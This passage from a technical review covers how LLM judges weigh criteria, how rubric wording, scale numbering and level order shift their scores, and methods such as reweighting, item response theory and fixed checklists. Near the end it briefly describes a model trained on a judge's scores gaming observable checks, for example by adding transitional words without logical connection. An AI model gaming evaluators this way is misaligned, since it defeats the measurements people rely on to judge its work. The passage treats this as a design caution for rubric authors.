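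Nearly a third of that gain came from RM-Bench. In the RM-Bench pairs used, the correct response was plain and the alternative was elaborate, so the new weights could predict the label from style alone. Without RM-Bench, the average gain was 3.99 percentage points. On JudgeBench, reweighting lowered agreement by 2.35 points.

The target weights also depend on whose labels the evaluator adopts. Choosing the more verbose response matches 79% of the labels in the Nectar dataset but only 27% in PPE Best-of-K. The evaluator has to choose a standard before reweighting can move the judge towards it.

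The researchers tested whether naming the important criteria in a rubric could give the same control with less work. For each of four judges on each dataset, they found the six attributes with the largest weights and wrote them into a rubric. They then fitted weights to the judge's verdicts under the rubric and measured how closely those weights matched the target weights. In the table, a similarity of 100 means identical relative weights. The reweighting column uses the same six attributes.

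| Judge | Agreement with labels, no rubric | With rubric | With reweighting | Similarity to target weights, no rubric | With rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.79% | 66.83% | 68.58% | 58.89 | 54.20 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.74% | 68.14% | 70.94% | 60.46 | 74.26 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.79% | 73.33% | 73.26% | 51.21 | 71.53 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.91% | 68.07% | 70.69% | 69.89 | 71.87 |

Adding a rubric brought every judge closer to the labels, but it didn't reliably bring their weights closer to the target weights. Two judges' weights moved much closer, one judge's hardly moved, and Qwen3.5-4B's moved further away. Naming a criterion can evidently change how much weight a judge gives it without bringing that weight to the intended level. The rubrics left the judge to decide the relative importance of the six criteria, so a rubric that states how to trade them off might do better.

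The similarity figures are less reliable for comparing prompts because the researchers fitted the weights under the rubric to attribute readings collected without it. If the rubric changed how a judge understood "insightful", for example, this would appear as a change in weight. Those readings also predicted verdicts given under the rubric less well for all four judges, by 2.6 to 3.5 percentage points. The rubric may have changed the readings, or the judges may have combined them in a way that a weighted sum describes less well.

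### Comparing two wordings

To test whether rewording a prompt changes the judge's weights, an evaluator can collect the attribute readings once, under a fixed prompt, and reuse them for every variant. The judge then gives an overall verdict on every pair at least twice under each variant, and the evaluator fits separate weights to each run. The rewording has an effect if the weights differ more between variants than between runs of the same variant.

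A permutation test checks whether chance could explain the difference between the two variants' weights. For each question, a program randomly decides whether to swap the two variants' verdicts on all of that question's answer pairs. It then refits both sets of weights and records how far apart they are. Repeating this a thousand or more times gives the range of differences that chance alone would produce. If the real difference is larger than almost all of them, the wording probably changed the weights or the meaning of the criteria.

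It helps to choose a handful of attributes in advance. With 87 attributes and a 5% significance level, about four would appear to change by chance. A long list also needs a lot of data. Cao and colleagues fitted all 87 weights within single datasets, then split each dataset in half to estimate how reproducible the weights were. The resulting correlation was 0.702 on RewardBench, which had 4,481 pairs, and 0.225 on JudgeBench, which had 617. An evaluator with a few hundred pairs should probably fit no more than five or six attributes, and should favour pairs in which those attributes conflict.

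If the weights differ, the next step is to collect the attribute readings again under each variant. Cao and colleagues propose counting how many readings reverse from one prompt to the other, including only those that are stable within each prompt. Many reversals on a single attribute suggest that the judge interprets that criterion differently under the two prompts. If the readings stay the same while the weights change, the judge is more likely weighing the same qualities differently.

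The procedure also works for personas and framing. An evaluator could compare verdicts with and without a sentence telling the judge that it is a strict examiner, or that the answers come from students. The fit can show whether the examiner persona only made the judge stricter, as intended, or also made it give more weight to grammar.

In pointwise judging, a change in strictness alone should move the intercept and leave the weights unchanged. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) describes a case where checking whether the weights moved would be useful. The judge, gpt-4o-mini, was meant to flag database queries that did not faithfully reflect a user's question. It flagged too many with the original prompt and too few after each of the four changes the researchers tried: asking for step-by-step thinking, adding definitions of the verdicts,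 removing a preview of the query's results, and telling the judge to be conservative.

A shift in the judge's threshold would naturally explain why such different changes had the same effect. The judge would also flag fewer queries if it gave less weight to one common kind of fault, and error counts alone can't show which happened. To find out, the evaluator would need to score the queries for each kind of fault and fit a model that predicts the judge's verdicts from those scores.

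Wording can also change which judges are stricter. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) had 12 judges score student essays and compared their average scores with human ones. On a scale from 0 to 1,000, the strictest judge scored 219 points lower on average than the most lenient. A reworded Portuguese rubric kept the judges in mostly the same order from lenient to strict, with a rank correlation of 0.89. The correlation was only 0.56 for English essays and an English rubric.

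### Editing one attribute

Regression on existing texts shows which attributes correlate with a favourable verdict, but not whether they cause it. For stronger evidence, an evaluator can change a single attribute of a text and ask the judge for a verdict on both versions. If the only difference is added padding, a consistent change in the verdict must come from the padding. Chen and colleagues edited scientific claims in this way, making some broader and others more emphatic.

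To study the effect of prompt wording, the evaluator makes the same edits to the texts under each wording and compares how the pass rate changes. If padding lowers the pass rate from 70% to 60% under one wording and from 70% to 45% under another, the judge penalizes padding more under the second. The comparison is less clear if the pass rates differ before the edit. A judge that passes 99% of the original texts may still pass most of them after the edit, even if it weighs padding just as heavily.

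A result under one rubric doesn't establish which criteria a judge will weigh under another. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports verbosity bias below 0.011 across its judges, but under only one pairwise rubric. The same judges could show a larger bias under a rubric that emphasizes thoroughness.

Few edits change only one attribute. Shortening an answer often removes information, and adding detail creates new opportunities for mistakes. A control edit of about the same size, such as a paraphrase that keeps the length and content, shows how much the verdict changes merely because the text is different. Editing is also slow if there are many attributes to test, so it makes sense to use regression first to find the attributes whose weights seem to change, then use edits to check the most important ones.

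### When one impression affects every score

Fitted weights are reliable only if the attribute scores behind them are accurate. The halo effect, in which a general impression or one criterion influences the scores for others, can distort those scores. Suppose a judge decides only on accuracy but also tends to rate accurate answers as clearer. A regression may divide the weight between accuracy and clarity, and the evaluator will wrongly conclude that clarity affected the judge's decisions. If the scores all follow the judge's overall preference, the regression will fit very well but won't show which criteria led to that preference.

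Results from Cao and colleagues suggest that a judge's readings of the attributes do not generally follow its preferred answer when each attribute has its own call. If they did, judges that chose different winners would usually disagree about the attributes too. Correctness is more worrying. Judges that chose the same winner agreed about the final answer 91.9% of the time, compared with only 66.0% for judges that chose different winners. Disagreement about correctness may have led judges to choose different winners, or their preferences may have influenced how they read correctness, and the data fit both explanations.

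Halo is hard to measure because good essays tend to be good in several respects, so their scores on different criteria can be similar even without halo. To account for this in an essay-scoring audit, Sunkavalli fitted a model that predicts each score from the essay's quality, the criterion's difficulty and the judge's strictness. Sunkavalli then measured halo as the average correlation between criteria in the part of the scores that the model doesn't explain. Sunkavalli pre-registered the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data.

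The 12 judges had an average halo of 0.264 on 977 Brazilian practice essays scored on five criteria, with individual judges ranging from 0.15 to 0.49. Trained human raters had values close to zero on one set of English essays and 0.26 on another. The human values averaged 0.148, which made the judges look worse, but the judges and humans had scored different essays in different languages, using different criteria.

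Sunkavalli then had judges score the two English sets on the same criteria as the human raters and fitted one model to all the scores for each set, which reversed the result.

| | Two human raters | Judges, median | Judges, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| First English set | 0.36 and 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.07 to 0.36 |
| Second English set | 0.53 and 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.27 to 0.58 |

The human raters' halo values rose from 0.00–0.26 to 0.36–0.59, although the raters had not rescored anything. Only the calibration had changed, because the model now included the judges' scores as well. A halo value therefore means little without the model and essays that produced it. Sunkavalli warns against comparing values across studies that use different models or essays, and regards the comparison with humans as unresolved, partly because the second analysis was not pre-registered and began only after the first result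 was known.

An evaluator who compares halo under two wordings should likewise use the same texts and fit one statistical model to all the scores. Collecting each score separately also seems to reduce halo. Among six inexpensive judges, scoring each criterion in its own call lowered the median halo from 0.31 to 0.16, although one judge did not improve.

### When the judge's own scores do not explain its verdict

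An evaluator can also check whether a judge's overall verdict follows from its scores on the rubric's criteria. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) did this on Arena-Hard Auto in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*. Each judge compared two responses on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and gave an overall verdict in the same call. The researchers used regression to predict the overall verdict from the five scores. The table gives the share of the variation in the verdicts that the scores left unexplained. The ranges cover two sets of compared models.

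| Judge | Unexplained variation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0% to 60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4% to 90.5% |

Feuer and colleagues probably go too far in interpreting a large unexplained share as a departure from the rubric. Their prompt told the judge to consider how much each criterion should count in the domain of the question, so a judge that followed it might weight correctness more for a coding question than for a request for a poem. A regression with a single set of weights would count that difference as unexplained variation. Random changes between runs would also add to the unexplained share, as would unreadable answers, which the researchers recorded as "no preference".

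Even so, the difference between 26% and 90% is large for judges with the same rubric. Whatever the reason, the criterion scores from DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning are nearly useless for explaining its verdicts. A user who saw high scores for correctness and safety could infer little about which response won.

The measure could also help compare prompts. If one wording leaves much more variation unexplained than another, and the judge is equally consistent on repeats of both, then something outside the listed criteria may be affecting the verdicts under the first wording. The comparison has to use individual verdicts because averaging can hide the unexplained variation. After Feuer and colleagues converted the verdicts into overall ratings of the compared models, the same kind of regression explained almost all the variation.

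### How far to trust the weights

Feuer and colleagues also found that the scores for most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93. Five scores this closely correlated contain little more information than one. The regression can still measure how well they predict the verdict as a group, but it can't reliably estimate how much each one contributes.

Overlapping attributes cause the same problem in longer lists. The 87 attributes in JudgeProfile include depth, explanatory depth, breadth, detail level and elaboration. Depth had the smallest average weight of all 87, probably because the fit assigned its weight to similar attributes, not because the judges ignored it. When attributes overlap, weight can also shift between them from one fit to the next under the same prompt. This widens the repeat baseline and makes a real effect of wording hard to detect. An evaluator can combine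 similar attributes or look for texts in which they differ, such as long answers with little detail.

A set of weights can predict well even if the individual weights are wrong. Reweighting with only 32 labels per dataset improved Qwen3.5-4B's agreement with the reference labels by 2.2 percentage points. But 32 labels are too few to determine 87 weights, so many other sets of weights would presumably have predicted about as well.

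The weighted sum is an assumption. A judge might reject any answer with a dangerous error, no matter how good the rest is, and a sum can only approximate this. Feuer and colleagues tried adding squares and products of the criterion scores, which let the effect of one criterion depend on another. This explained only about 2 to 4 percent more of the variation, so interactions of that kind don't seem to be the main thing missing from their model. The weights could still vary with the question, which an evaluator can check by fitting the model separately to coding questions and writing questions, if there are enough of each.

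The readings that Cao and colleagues used also record only which response has more of an attribute, not how much more, so a trivial difference in accuracy counts the same as a large one. If a prompt's wording made the judge ignore trivial differences but treat large ones as before, the fit would show a lower weight on accuracy.

Finally, the weights describe only behaviour, so a judge with a weight on brevity might be responding to something that usually accompanies it, such as the absence of a closing summary. This makes no practical difference while new texts resemble the old ones, but it matters if a model trained on the judge's scores learns to leave out the summary without making its texts any shorter.

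## Writing criteria that hold up when reworded

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that a model applying an open criterion has to choose one interpretation. For example, a judge asked to rate "coherence" without further explanation must first decide what coherence requires. Several readings are reasonable, so a small difference elsewhere in the prompt may be enough to favour one of them. According to assessment research from 1997 cited in *ExecRubrics* (2026), vague criteria also lead human raters to interpret a rubric inconsistently or fall back on a general impression.

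*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* used three prompts that each define coherence differently. One defines it as the quality of all the sentences taken together, another as whether a reply validly continues the conversation, and the third as being logically consistent and well structured. A logical, well-structured answer to the wrong question is coherent under the third definition but not under the second. The term's vagueness may partly explain why rewording reduced judges' agreement more on coherence than on any other task in JudgeSense, although the five-point scale also contributed.

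### Turning "coherent" into checks

Suppose a judge has to decide whether this invented news summary is coherent:

> The council approved a new bridge on Tuesday. Residents had complained for years about the ferry. The bridge will cost £4 million, and work starts in March.

One judge could reasonably pass the summary because all four sentences concern the same river crossing and don't conflict, and another could reasonably fail it because the second sentence has no stated link to the first and the word "it" seems at first to mean the ferry. A prompt that mentions "flow" might make a judge more likely to fail the summary, while one that asks whether it "makes sense as a whole" might make the same judge more likely to pass it.

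The rubric's author can replace the single word with checks that point to something in the text:

| Check | Result for the summary |
|---|---|
| No two sentences contradict each other | Pass |
| Any event out of time order has a signal such as "had" or "earlier" | Pass |
| Every sentence after the first refers to something already mentioned | Fail: the second mentions neither the council nor the bridge |
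| Each pronoun could refer to only one thing mentioned before it | Fail: "it" could be the bridge or the ferry |

The author also has to say how the checks combine. This text fails if a coherent text must pass all four, but passes if only contradictions are serious enough to fail a text. Either rule settles the verdict, and rewording the pronoun check is unlikely to change that verdict, because the judge still has to look at the same "it" in the text.

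A judge must still decide whether a possible but unlikely reading counts, since most readers would work out that £4 million is the cost of the bridge. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* gives the example of a policy that clearly defines "harmful content" but leaves open how harmful something must be before a moderator removes it.

There is some evidence that naming observable features helps. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared judges' scores with human scores on several essay traits. Every judge did best on cohesion, where the rubric names devices such as reference and transitional words, with exact agreement between 35.8% and 44.6%. This evidence is limited to one trait on one set of essays, and the judges still scored cohesion about half a point lower than people did.

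The same study shows how much a vague criterion can leave out. Two sets of dialogue used the same description of an "interesting" response. Judges scored 0.73 to 1.03 points below the human raters on one set, but 0.01 to 0.31 below on the other. The study suggests that people rated each response relative to the others in its set, which the description doesn't mention.

### Whether more detail helps depends on the judge

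A longer rubric doesn't always make a judge more accurate. In *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, presented at the Educational Data Mining conference in June 2026, Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues tested this on 153 undergraduate psychology essays from three UK universities. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each marked every essay under 27 prompts, one for each combination of three factors with three versions each.

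| Factor | First version | Second version | Third version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | No rubric | Short description of each grade | Full rubric for the assignment |
| Calibration | None | How common grades are, such as "approximately 25%" receiving a First | The same, plus a warning that language models bunch scores near the middle |
| Scoring strategy | Give a mark directly | Assess substance, evidence and clarity, then give a mark | Choose a grade band, weigh the evidence for and against it, then give a mark |

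For each prompt, the researchers computed the judge's root mean square error, roughly its typical distance from the human mark, with large misses counting more. They then estimated how much of the variation in this error each factor explained. Brackets show 95% intervals.

| Factor | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Not significant | Not significant | 57% (29 to 78) |
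| Calibration | 24% (3 to 48) | Not significant | Not significant |
| Scoring strategy | 32% (6 to 56) | 35% (8 to 60) | Not significant |

These are shares of each judge's own variation, so they don't show which judge varied most. In a separate analysis of individual marks, prompt effects accounted for 2.0% of the variation for Gemini, 1.2% for Claude and 0.4% for GPT, all small compared with the differences between essays. Small shifts still matter if they all go the same way, since they can lower a whole cohort's marks.

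A large share for criteria also doesn't mean that more detailed criteria are better. Gemini had the lowest error of any judge at the first university with the full rubric, and at the third with no rubric. At the second university, Gemini with the full rubric had the highest error. The prompt there also lacked the warning about bunched scores, so the rubric may not have caused the error. But Gemini's prompts at the first and third universities differed only in their criteria, so these results don't support a simple rule of adding detail. More detail also doesn't necessarily give a judge more to observe. One of the short descriptions awards a mark of 70 or more for "critical analysis and original insight", which leaves a judge plenty to interpret.

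The worst result's error was 3.8 to 5.1 marks higher than the best result's, depending on the university. At the first university, the best result had an error of 5.84 marks and the worst 10.94. The worst setup was therefore less accurate than giving every essay the average mark, which would have produced an error of 6.95. But the best and worst results at each university came from different judges, so the gap combines the effects of the prompt and the model. Corsi and colleagues acknowledge that picking extremes from many results on about 50 essays also exaggerates the gap.

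The study doesn't directly test whether a factor's effect differs between judges. A factor can be significant for one judge and just miss significance for another even if its true effect is similar. The intervals are wide and the researchers report no repeat baseline, so I would be cautious about any particular percentage.

A prompt that works well for Gemini at one university may not work for Claude, or even for Gemini at another university. An evaluator who changes the judge should compare a few prompts again on texts with human scores, then check the best one on texts that weren't used to choose it. Corsi and colleagues have set aside 611 essays for that second step but have not yet reported the results.

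### Typos, line breaks and synonyms

The item response theory study tested much smaller changes. A program put typos in five prominent words of the prompt, added up to three line breaks, or replaced five verbs and adjectives with synonyms. Seven models scored the same material under the original prompt and the three altered versions.

Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it separates a student's ability from the difficulty of the exam questions. Here each judged text takes the place of a student, and each version of the prompt takes the place of a question. The model assumes that a text has one underlying quality θ, which is the same under every version. With σ as in the weight-fitting formula above,

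probability of a score of at least k = σ(α × (θ − βₖ))

The threshold βₖ is the quality at which the judge has a 50% chance of giving a score of k or more, and α is how sharply the version separates better texts from worse ones. Each version has its own α and thresholds. If a text's quality is θ = 1, and the version has α = 2 and β₄ = 0.5, the text has a 73% chance of scoring at least 4. If a typo raises β₄ to 1, the chance falls to 50%.

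The study's consistency measure, C_V, uses the estimated qualities. Under each version, texts with the same score should have similar quality. The researchers measure the spread of quality within each score, then average these spreads to get one number per version. C_V is the standard deviation of the four versions' averages divided by their mean. For example, average spreads of 0.20, 0.20, 0.22 and 0.18 give a C_V of 0.07, which is within the study's limit of 0.10, while 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.20 give 0.35, which is over the limit.

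C_V therefore measures whether a score stays equally precise, not whether a text keeps its score. If a typo turned every 5 into a 4, every 4 into a 3 and every 3 into a 2, the same texts would still share a score. The spreads wouldn't change, and C_V would be zero even though the judge had become stricter. C_V also has no baseline from repeated runs of the same prompt, so some of the variation may come from chance.

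To see whether clearer criteria help, the researchers rewrote the definitions for judging replies in a conversation. The original prompt defines coherence in one sentence, as a valid continuation of the conversation. The detailed prompt includes instructions to consider whether the reply addresses what came before and stays on topic, and it lists faults such as contradictions and topic drift. With the detailed definitions, the average C_V over five criteria fell from 0.21 to 0.12 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 0.23 to 0.19 for Qwen3-235B and from 0.15 to 0.12 for Qwen3-30B.

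Part of that improvement may come from the length of the new prompt. Five typos or three line breaks disturb a long prompt less than a short one. A fairer test would alter the same proportion of each prompt.

The researchers also asked for reasoning before the scores and report further gains. Averages over the same five criteria are less consistent.

| Judge | C_V with detailed criteria | With detailed criteria and reasoning |
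|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.28 | 0.24 |

Four judges became more consistent and three less so. As printed, the reasoning prompt also changes the scale for three criteria from 1–3 to 1–5, so the test can't isolate the effect of reasoning. Results for image judging were also mixed. With detailed criteria and reasoning, Gemini's C_V fell from 1.01 to 0.25 on one image-editing criterion and rose from 1.14 to 1.52 on another.

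Even replacing a word with a synonym could change the meaning of a criterion. One prompt defines coherence as being "logically consistent", and the program replaced "consistent" with "coherent", which made the definition circular. In the same prompt, it changed the question about complexity from how "sophisticated" a response is to how "complex" it is, but a convoluted answer can be complex without being sophisticated. Such substitutions affect a criterion less when it spells out observable checks, because its definition doesn't depend on one adjective.

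### Testing whether the criteria do their job

A precise criterion is useful only if the judge follows it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians, by reversing the meaning of a criterion while keeping the answer fixed. The verdict reversed as expected for only 16.8% of the answers written by a Gemma model and 32.2% of those by a Llama model.

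Some of the unchanged verdicts may have been correct. If a criterion changes from "explains the dose clearly" to "explains the dose confusingly", an answer that never mentions the dose fails both. Still, the figures are low enough to suggest that the judge often decided on something other than the criterion. Such a judge could easily pass a rewording test, so an evaluator should also try a few changes of meaning that should reverse the verdict. *Judge Reliability Harness*, an open-source testing library, includes both kinds of test, although it edits the material in a benchmark and not only the rubric.

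A rubric can also miss faults because it has no criterion for them. In *RubricRobustness* (ICLR 2026 workshop), Sharma, Kenstler and Liu altered responses in two benchmarks with rubrics, HealthBench and WildBench, by reversing the meaning of sentences, deleting sentences at random, or adding irrelevant ones. Scores fell steeply as more sentences were reversed, with slopes of about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench. Adding irrelevant sentences had much less effect. Often, more than 35% of the sentences had to be changed to lower the score by even a quarter.

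These tests don't change the rubric's wording, so they can't show whether its criteria hold up when reworded. They do show that if a checklist only checks for useful facts, an answer padded with irrelevant material can still get full marks. Whether that is a fault depends on the purpose of the evaluation, but a rubric author who cares about padding has to include a check for it.

Adding many criteria is not a reliable remedy, because extra criteria help only if some of them cover the fault in question. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) compared original medical answers with versions containing invented facts. On HealthBench questions with more criteria, the two versions received the same score less often, but the rubric's overall ability to tell them apart was almost uncorrelated with the number of criteria.

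### Fixing the rubric before judging starts

An evaluator can decide how to interpret a rubric once and reuse that interpretation, rather than rely on the judge to interpret the rubric the same way every time. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) call their version of this RULERS in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*.

First, a language model turns the rubric into a specification with traits, descriptions of the score levels, a checklist and rules about evidence. Software then saves the specification with a digital fingerprint so that any later change can be detected. The judge uses the same specification for every text.

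In the second step, software divides the text into numbered sentences and paragraphs. The judge marks each checklist item 0 for absent, 1 for partly present or 2 for clearly present, and supplies the evidence that the item requires. For an item about a claim, the evidence is an exact quotation, which software checks for in the cited sentence. For an item about organization, the evidence may be a whole paragraph. The software check can catch invented quotations, but not real ones that fail to support the judge's decision.

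The marks on each trait then become a score. If a trait has five items with marks of 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0, the total is 6 out of 10. On a scale from 1 to 6, that gives 1 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.

The third step adjusts the results to human standards. The researchers use 200 texts with human scores to fit a regression that predicts the human score from the trait scores and some other information. They then map the predictions so that their distribution resembles that of the human scores. In one example, an essay with trait scores of 4, 4, 3 and 3 received a final score of 4, the same as its human score.

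This step can bring back criteria that the rubric doesn't contain. In the worked example, the regression also takes essay length as an input. If longer essays tended to get higher human scores in the 200 examples, length could raise a new essay's score regardless of its checklist results.

Hong and colleagues measured agreement with human scores by quadratic weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and penalizes larger differences more heavily. A value of 1 means perfect agreement. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini. The middle column shows the results when the same adjustment is applied to scores the judge gave directly from the original rubric.

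| Texts | Direct scoring | Direct scoring, adjusted | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentative essays (ASAP 2.0) | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Summaries (SummHF) | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Essays by learners of English (DREsS) | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Text generated from data (WebNLG) | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The adjustment accounts for part of the gain. The remaining lead is large for both sets of essays but within the margin of error for summaries. The comparison somewhat favours RULERS, because its regression uses several trait scores and other signals, while the regression for direct scoring uses only one score.

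The researchers also tested each method with a reordered and a paraphrased version of the rubric, again using GPT-4o-mini. The paraphrase replaced "crystal clear and completely logical" with "distinct clarity and flawless reasoning", for example. RULERS agreed with human scores about as well on the original rubric as on both variants. Agreement tended to vary more for methods that read the rubric directly, although the difference was smaller on WebNLG, which has a short and simple rubric.

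This is encouraging, but overall agreement can stay similar even when individual scores change. It would be more informative to count the changed scores and compare that with how many change when the same prompt is rerun. The final adjustment probably helped too, since Hong and colleagues saw a weaker version of the same stability in another method that adjusts scores after judging.

Fixing the checklist in advance also moves some of the dependence on wording to the step where the rubric is converted. When the researchers converted each rubric three times, the main traits stayed the same and very few checklist items lacked support in the original, but the items varied. For summaries, the number of items that required a sentence quotation averaged 11.7 out of 20, with a standard deviation of 7.2. Saving one checklist gives the judge the same items for every text, but another conversion might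 have given different scores. An evaluator can test this by converting the rubric several times and comparing the resulting scores on a sample of texts.

RULERS also costs more to run. It used about 4,800 tokens (the units in which models process text) per argumentative essay, while direct scoring used about 1,400. Each new task adds the expense of 200 human scores.

### When the fixed standard is wrong

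Hong and colleagues warn that their method can preserve the ambiguities of a vague or incomplete rubric, and so can a checklist that a person writes. The checks in the bridge example will fail that summary every time, however they are worded. If most readers find the summary easy to follow, the judge will be consistently wrong, whereas with the vague criterion it would sometimes have passed the summary.

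Agreement between judges doesn't reveal the problem either. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics without human labels made LLM judges agree more with one another but not more with people. It also cites earlier work in which concrete examples improved a rubric, but having a language model expand the criteria made the results worse. An author who uses a model to draft checks should therefore read each one and ask whether a text that fails it would be worse.

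Observable checks can be gamed when a model trains on the judge's scores. A check for transitional words is easy to apply, but a model can satisfy it by adding "however" and "therefore" to sentences that have no logical connection. Before finalizing a checklist, its author can try to write a bad text that passes every check and a good text that fails. If either is easy to write, the checklist needs more work, even if the judge's verdicts stay the same when the checklist is reworded.

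## Choosing the score scale and the order of the rubric

Even when a rubric's criteria are precise, the way it numbers and orders the score levels may affect the judge's score. Each level has a description, a number and a position in the list, and only the description is supposed to matter. If the last line of a rubric reads "5 = excellent", a judge may give a 5 because it found the text excellent, or because it tends to write 5 or pick the last option. An evaluator can test for these tendencies by changing the number or position while keeping the description the same.

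Some judges favour certain numbers. In *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Fujinuma (2025) had small open-weight models rate the coherence of news summaries from 2 to 6. Two Llama models gave mostly 4s, while two Qwen models tended to give 2s.

### Reversing the scale

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested seven judges by turning the scale upside down. The judge first scores every text on an ordinary scale, where 5 means excellent and 1 means very poor. It then scores the same texts with the numbers swapped, so that 1 means excellent. Subtracting from 6 puts the new score back on the ordinary scale:

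converted score = 6 − reversed score

A judge that follows the descriptions gives an excellent text 5 on the original scale and 1 on the reversed scale, which converts to 5, so the two scores agree. A judge that always writes 4 gives 4 on both scales, but the reversed score converts to 2, so the two scores disagree.

The judge also scores every text a second time on the ordinary scale, which gives its repeat baseline. The researchers then compute:

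deficit = agreement between identical runs − agreement across directions

The table gives results for four of the judges on SummEval, a set of news summaries. Kim and colleagues calculated the deficits before rounding.

| Judge | Agreement across directions | Agreement between identical runs | Deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.808 | 0.977 | 0.169 |
| gpt-5.4 | 0.819 | 0.862 | 0.042 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 0.652 | 0.901 | 0.249 |
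| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.779 | 0.806 | 0.027 |

The reversal reduces Gemma-4-31B's agreement about four times as much as gpt-5.4's, although the two models look about equally robust in the first column. Gemma almost always gives the same scores in identical runs, so most of its disagreement comes from the reversal, while gpt-5.4 changes 14% of its scores between such runs. Noise can hide part of an effect, as it does in rewording tests, but at gpt-5.4's level it would probably hide only about a fifth.

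Across five benchmarks, 34 of the 35 judge-benchmark pairs had a positive deficit, and 30 exceeded the researchers' practical reference point of 0.02. In 25 of those 30, the 95% interval also lay above zero. The 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 had larger deficits than the 27-billion-parameter version on four of the five benchmarks, so a larger model does not necessarily have a smaller deficit.

On SummEval, six of the seven judges had their smallest deficit on consistency, the criterion that a summary's claims match its source, and their largest on coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues suggest that a judge relies less on the numbers when it can check a criterion against something outside the response. They offer this only as a hypothesis, because safety was among the most affected qualities on another benchmark even though its criteria were fairly explicit.

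Reversing "1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent)" to "1 (excellent) to 5 (very poor)" changes both the number that means "excellent" and where the word appears in the prompt, so the test can't separate the two effects. A judge might also call a text excellent in its reasoning but then score it 5, following the more familiar direction, which becomes a 1 when converted back to the original scale.

The size of the score changes could help distinguish these explanations. Habit would produce jumps of four points for the best and worst texts and no change for middling ones, since a 3 stays a 3 when the scale is reversed (6 − 3 = 3). A mild preference for a number would more often move a score by one point. Kim and colleagues report only whether the scores matched exactly, so an evaluator who repeats the test should also check how far they moved.

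When the scale is reversed, every mention of it in the prompt has to be reversed too. The ordinary prompt for SummEval tells the judge to give 5, the "top score", only when flaws are hard to find. If the reversed prompt kept that sentence, it would contradict itself and inflate the deficit. The researchers say that the prompts are identical apart from the score scale, but they print only the ordinary version.

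### Averaging the two directions

Kim and colleagues propose scoring each text once on the ordinary scale and once on the reversed scale, converting the reversed score back, and averaging the two. Averaging raised the rank correlation with human ratings in 13 of 14 cases, by 0.003 to 0.040, compared with a single ordinary run. On three benchmarks that label one answer as better, accuracy rose in 17 of 21 cases and fell in two.

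Those figures compare two calls to the judge with one. For four open-weight judges, the researchers also ran a fairer comparison in which every method used two calls. With Gemma-4-31B on RewardBench, mixing directions was 2.84 percentage points more accurate than two ordinary runs, but only 0.19 points more accurate than two reversed runs. The reversed scale alone therefore accounts for nearly all of the gain over ordinary runs. In none of the 20 combinations did mixing directions clearly beat both alternatives.

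Averaging also creates half-points, which can break ties. For example, two answers that both score 4 in a single run may average 4 and 4.5. Some of the gain over a single run may come from this finer scale rather than from removing a bias.

Averaging the scores from the two directions cancels a bias only if the bias shifts them by equal amounts in opposite ways. A preference for the number 4 doesn't do this for every text, because it pulls ordinary scores towards 4 and converted scores towards 2. The average then moves towards 3, which replaces a bias towards high scores with one towards the middle. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites earlier findings that LLM judges already avoid extreme ratings, and averaging could make that worse.

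### New labels and a new order

Li, Dou and colleagues changed other parts of the layout in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). Their baseline prompt lists levels 1 to 5 in ascending order. They reversed or shuffled the list, or replaced the numbers with letters or Roman numerals, but kept each level's description the same. The table's first two columns of figures show how many scores changed on BiGGen Bench, a set of responses with human ratings. The last column counts how often the judge's rank correlation with human scores rose, across five judges and two benchmarks.

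| Change to the prompt | Scores changed, GPT-4o | Scores changed, Qwen3-8B | Correlation with people rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels listed from 5 to 1 | 23.6% | 46.2% | 8 of 10 |
| Levels in random order | 22.6% | 34.9% | 3 of 10 |
| Letters E to A | 18.2% | 30.5% | 5 of 10 |
| Roman numerals | 16.5% | 33.0% | 3 of 10 |

The researchers did not measure a repeat baseline, so some of these changes are probably noise, even though they set the temperature to zero.

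Li, Dou and colleagues recommend unconventional but meaningful scales, such as listing the levels from best to worst or using letters, and advise against a random order. Their results give this only modest support. Listing the levels from 5 to 1 raised the correlation with human scores by an average of 0.009, letters made almost no difference on average, and Roman numerals hurt more often than they helped. GPT-4o did slightly better with Roman numerals on both benchmarks, so they may be worth testing with that judge, but not using everywhere.

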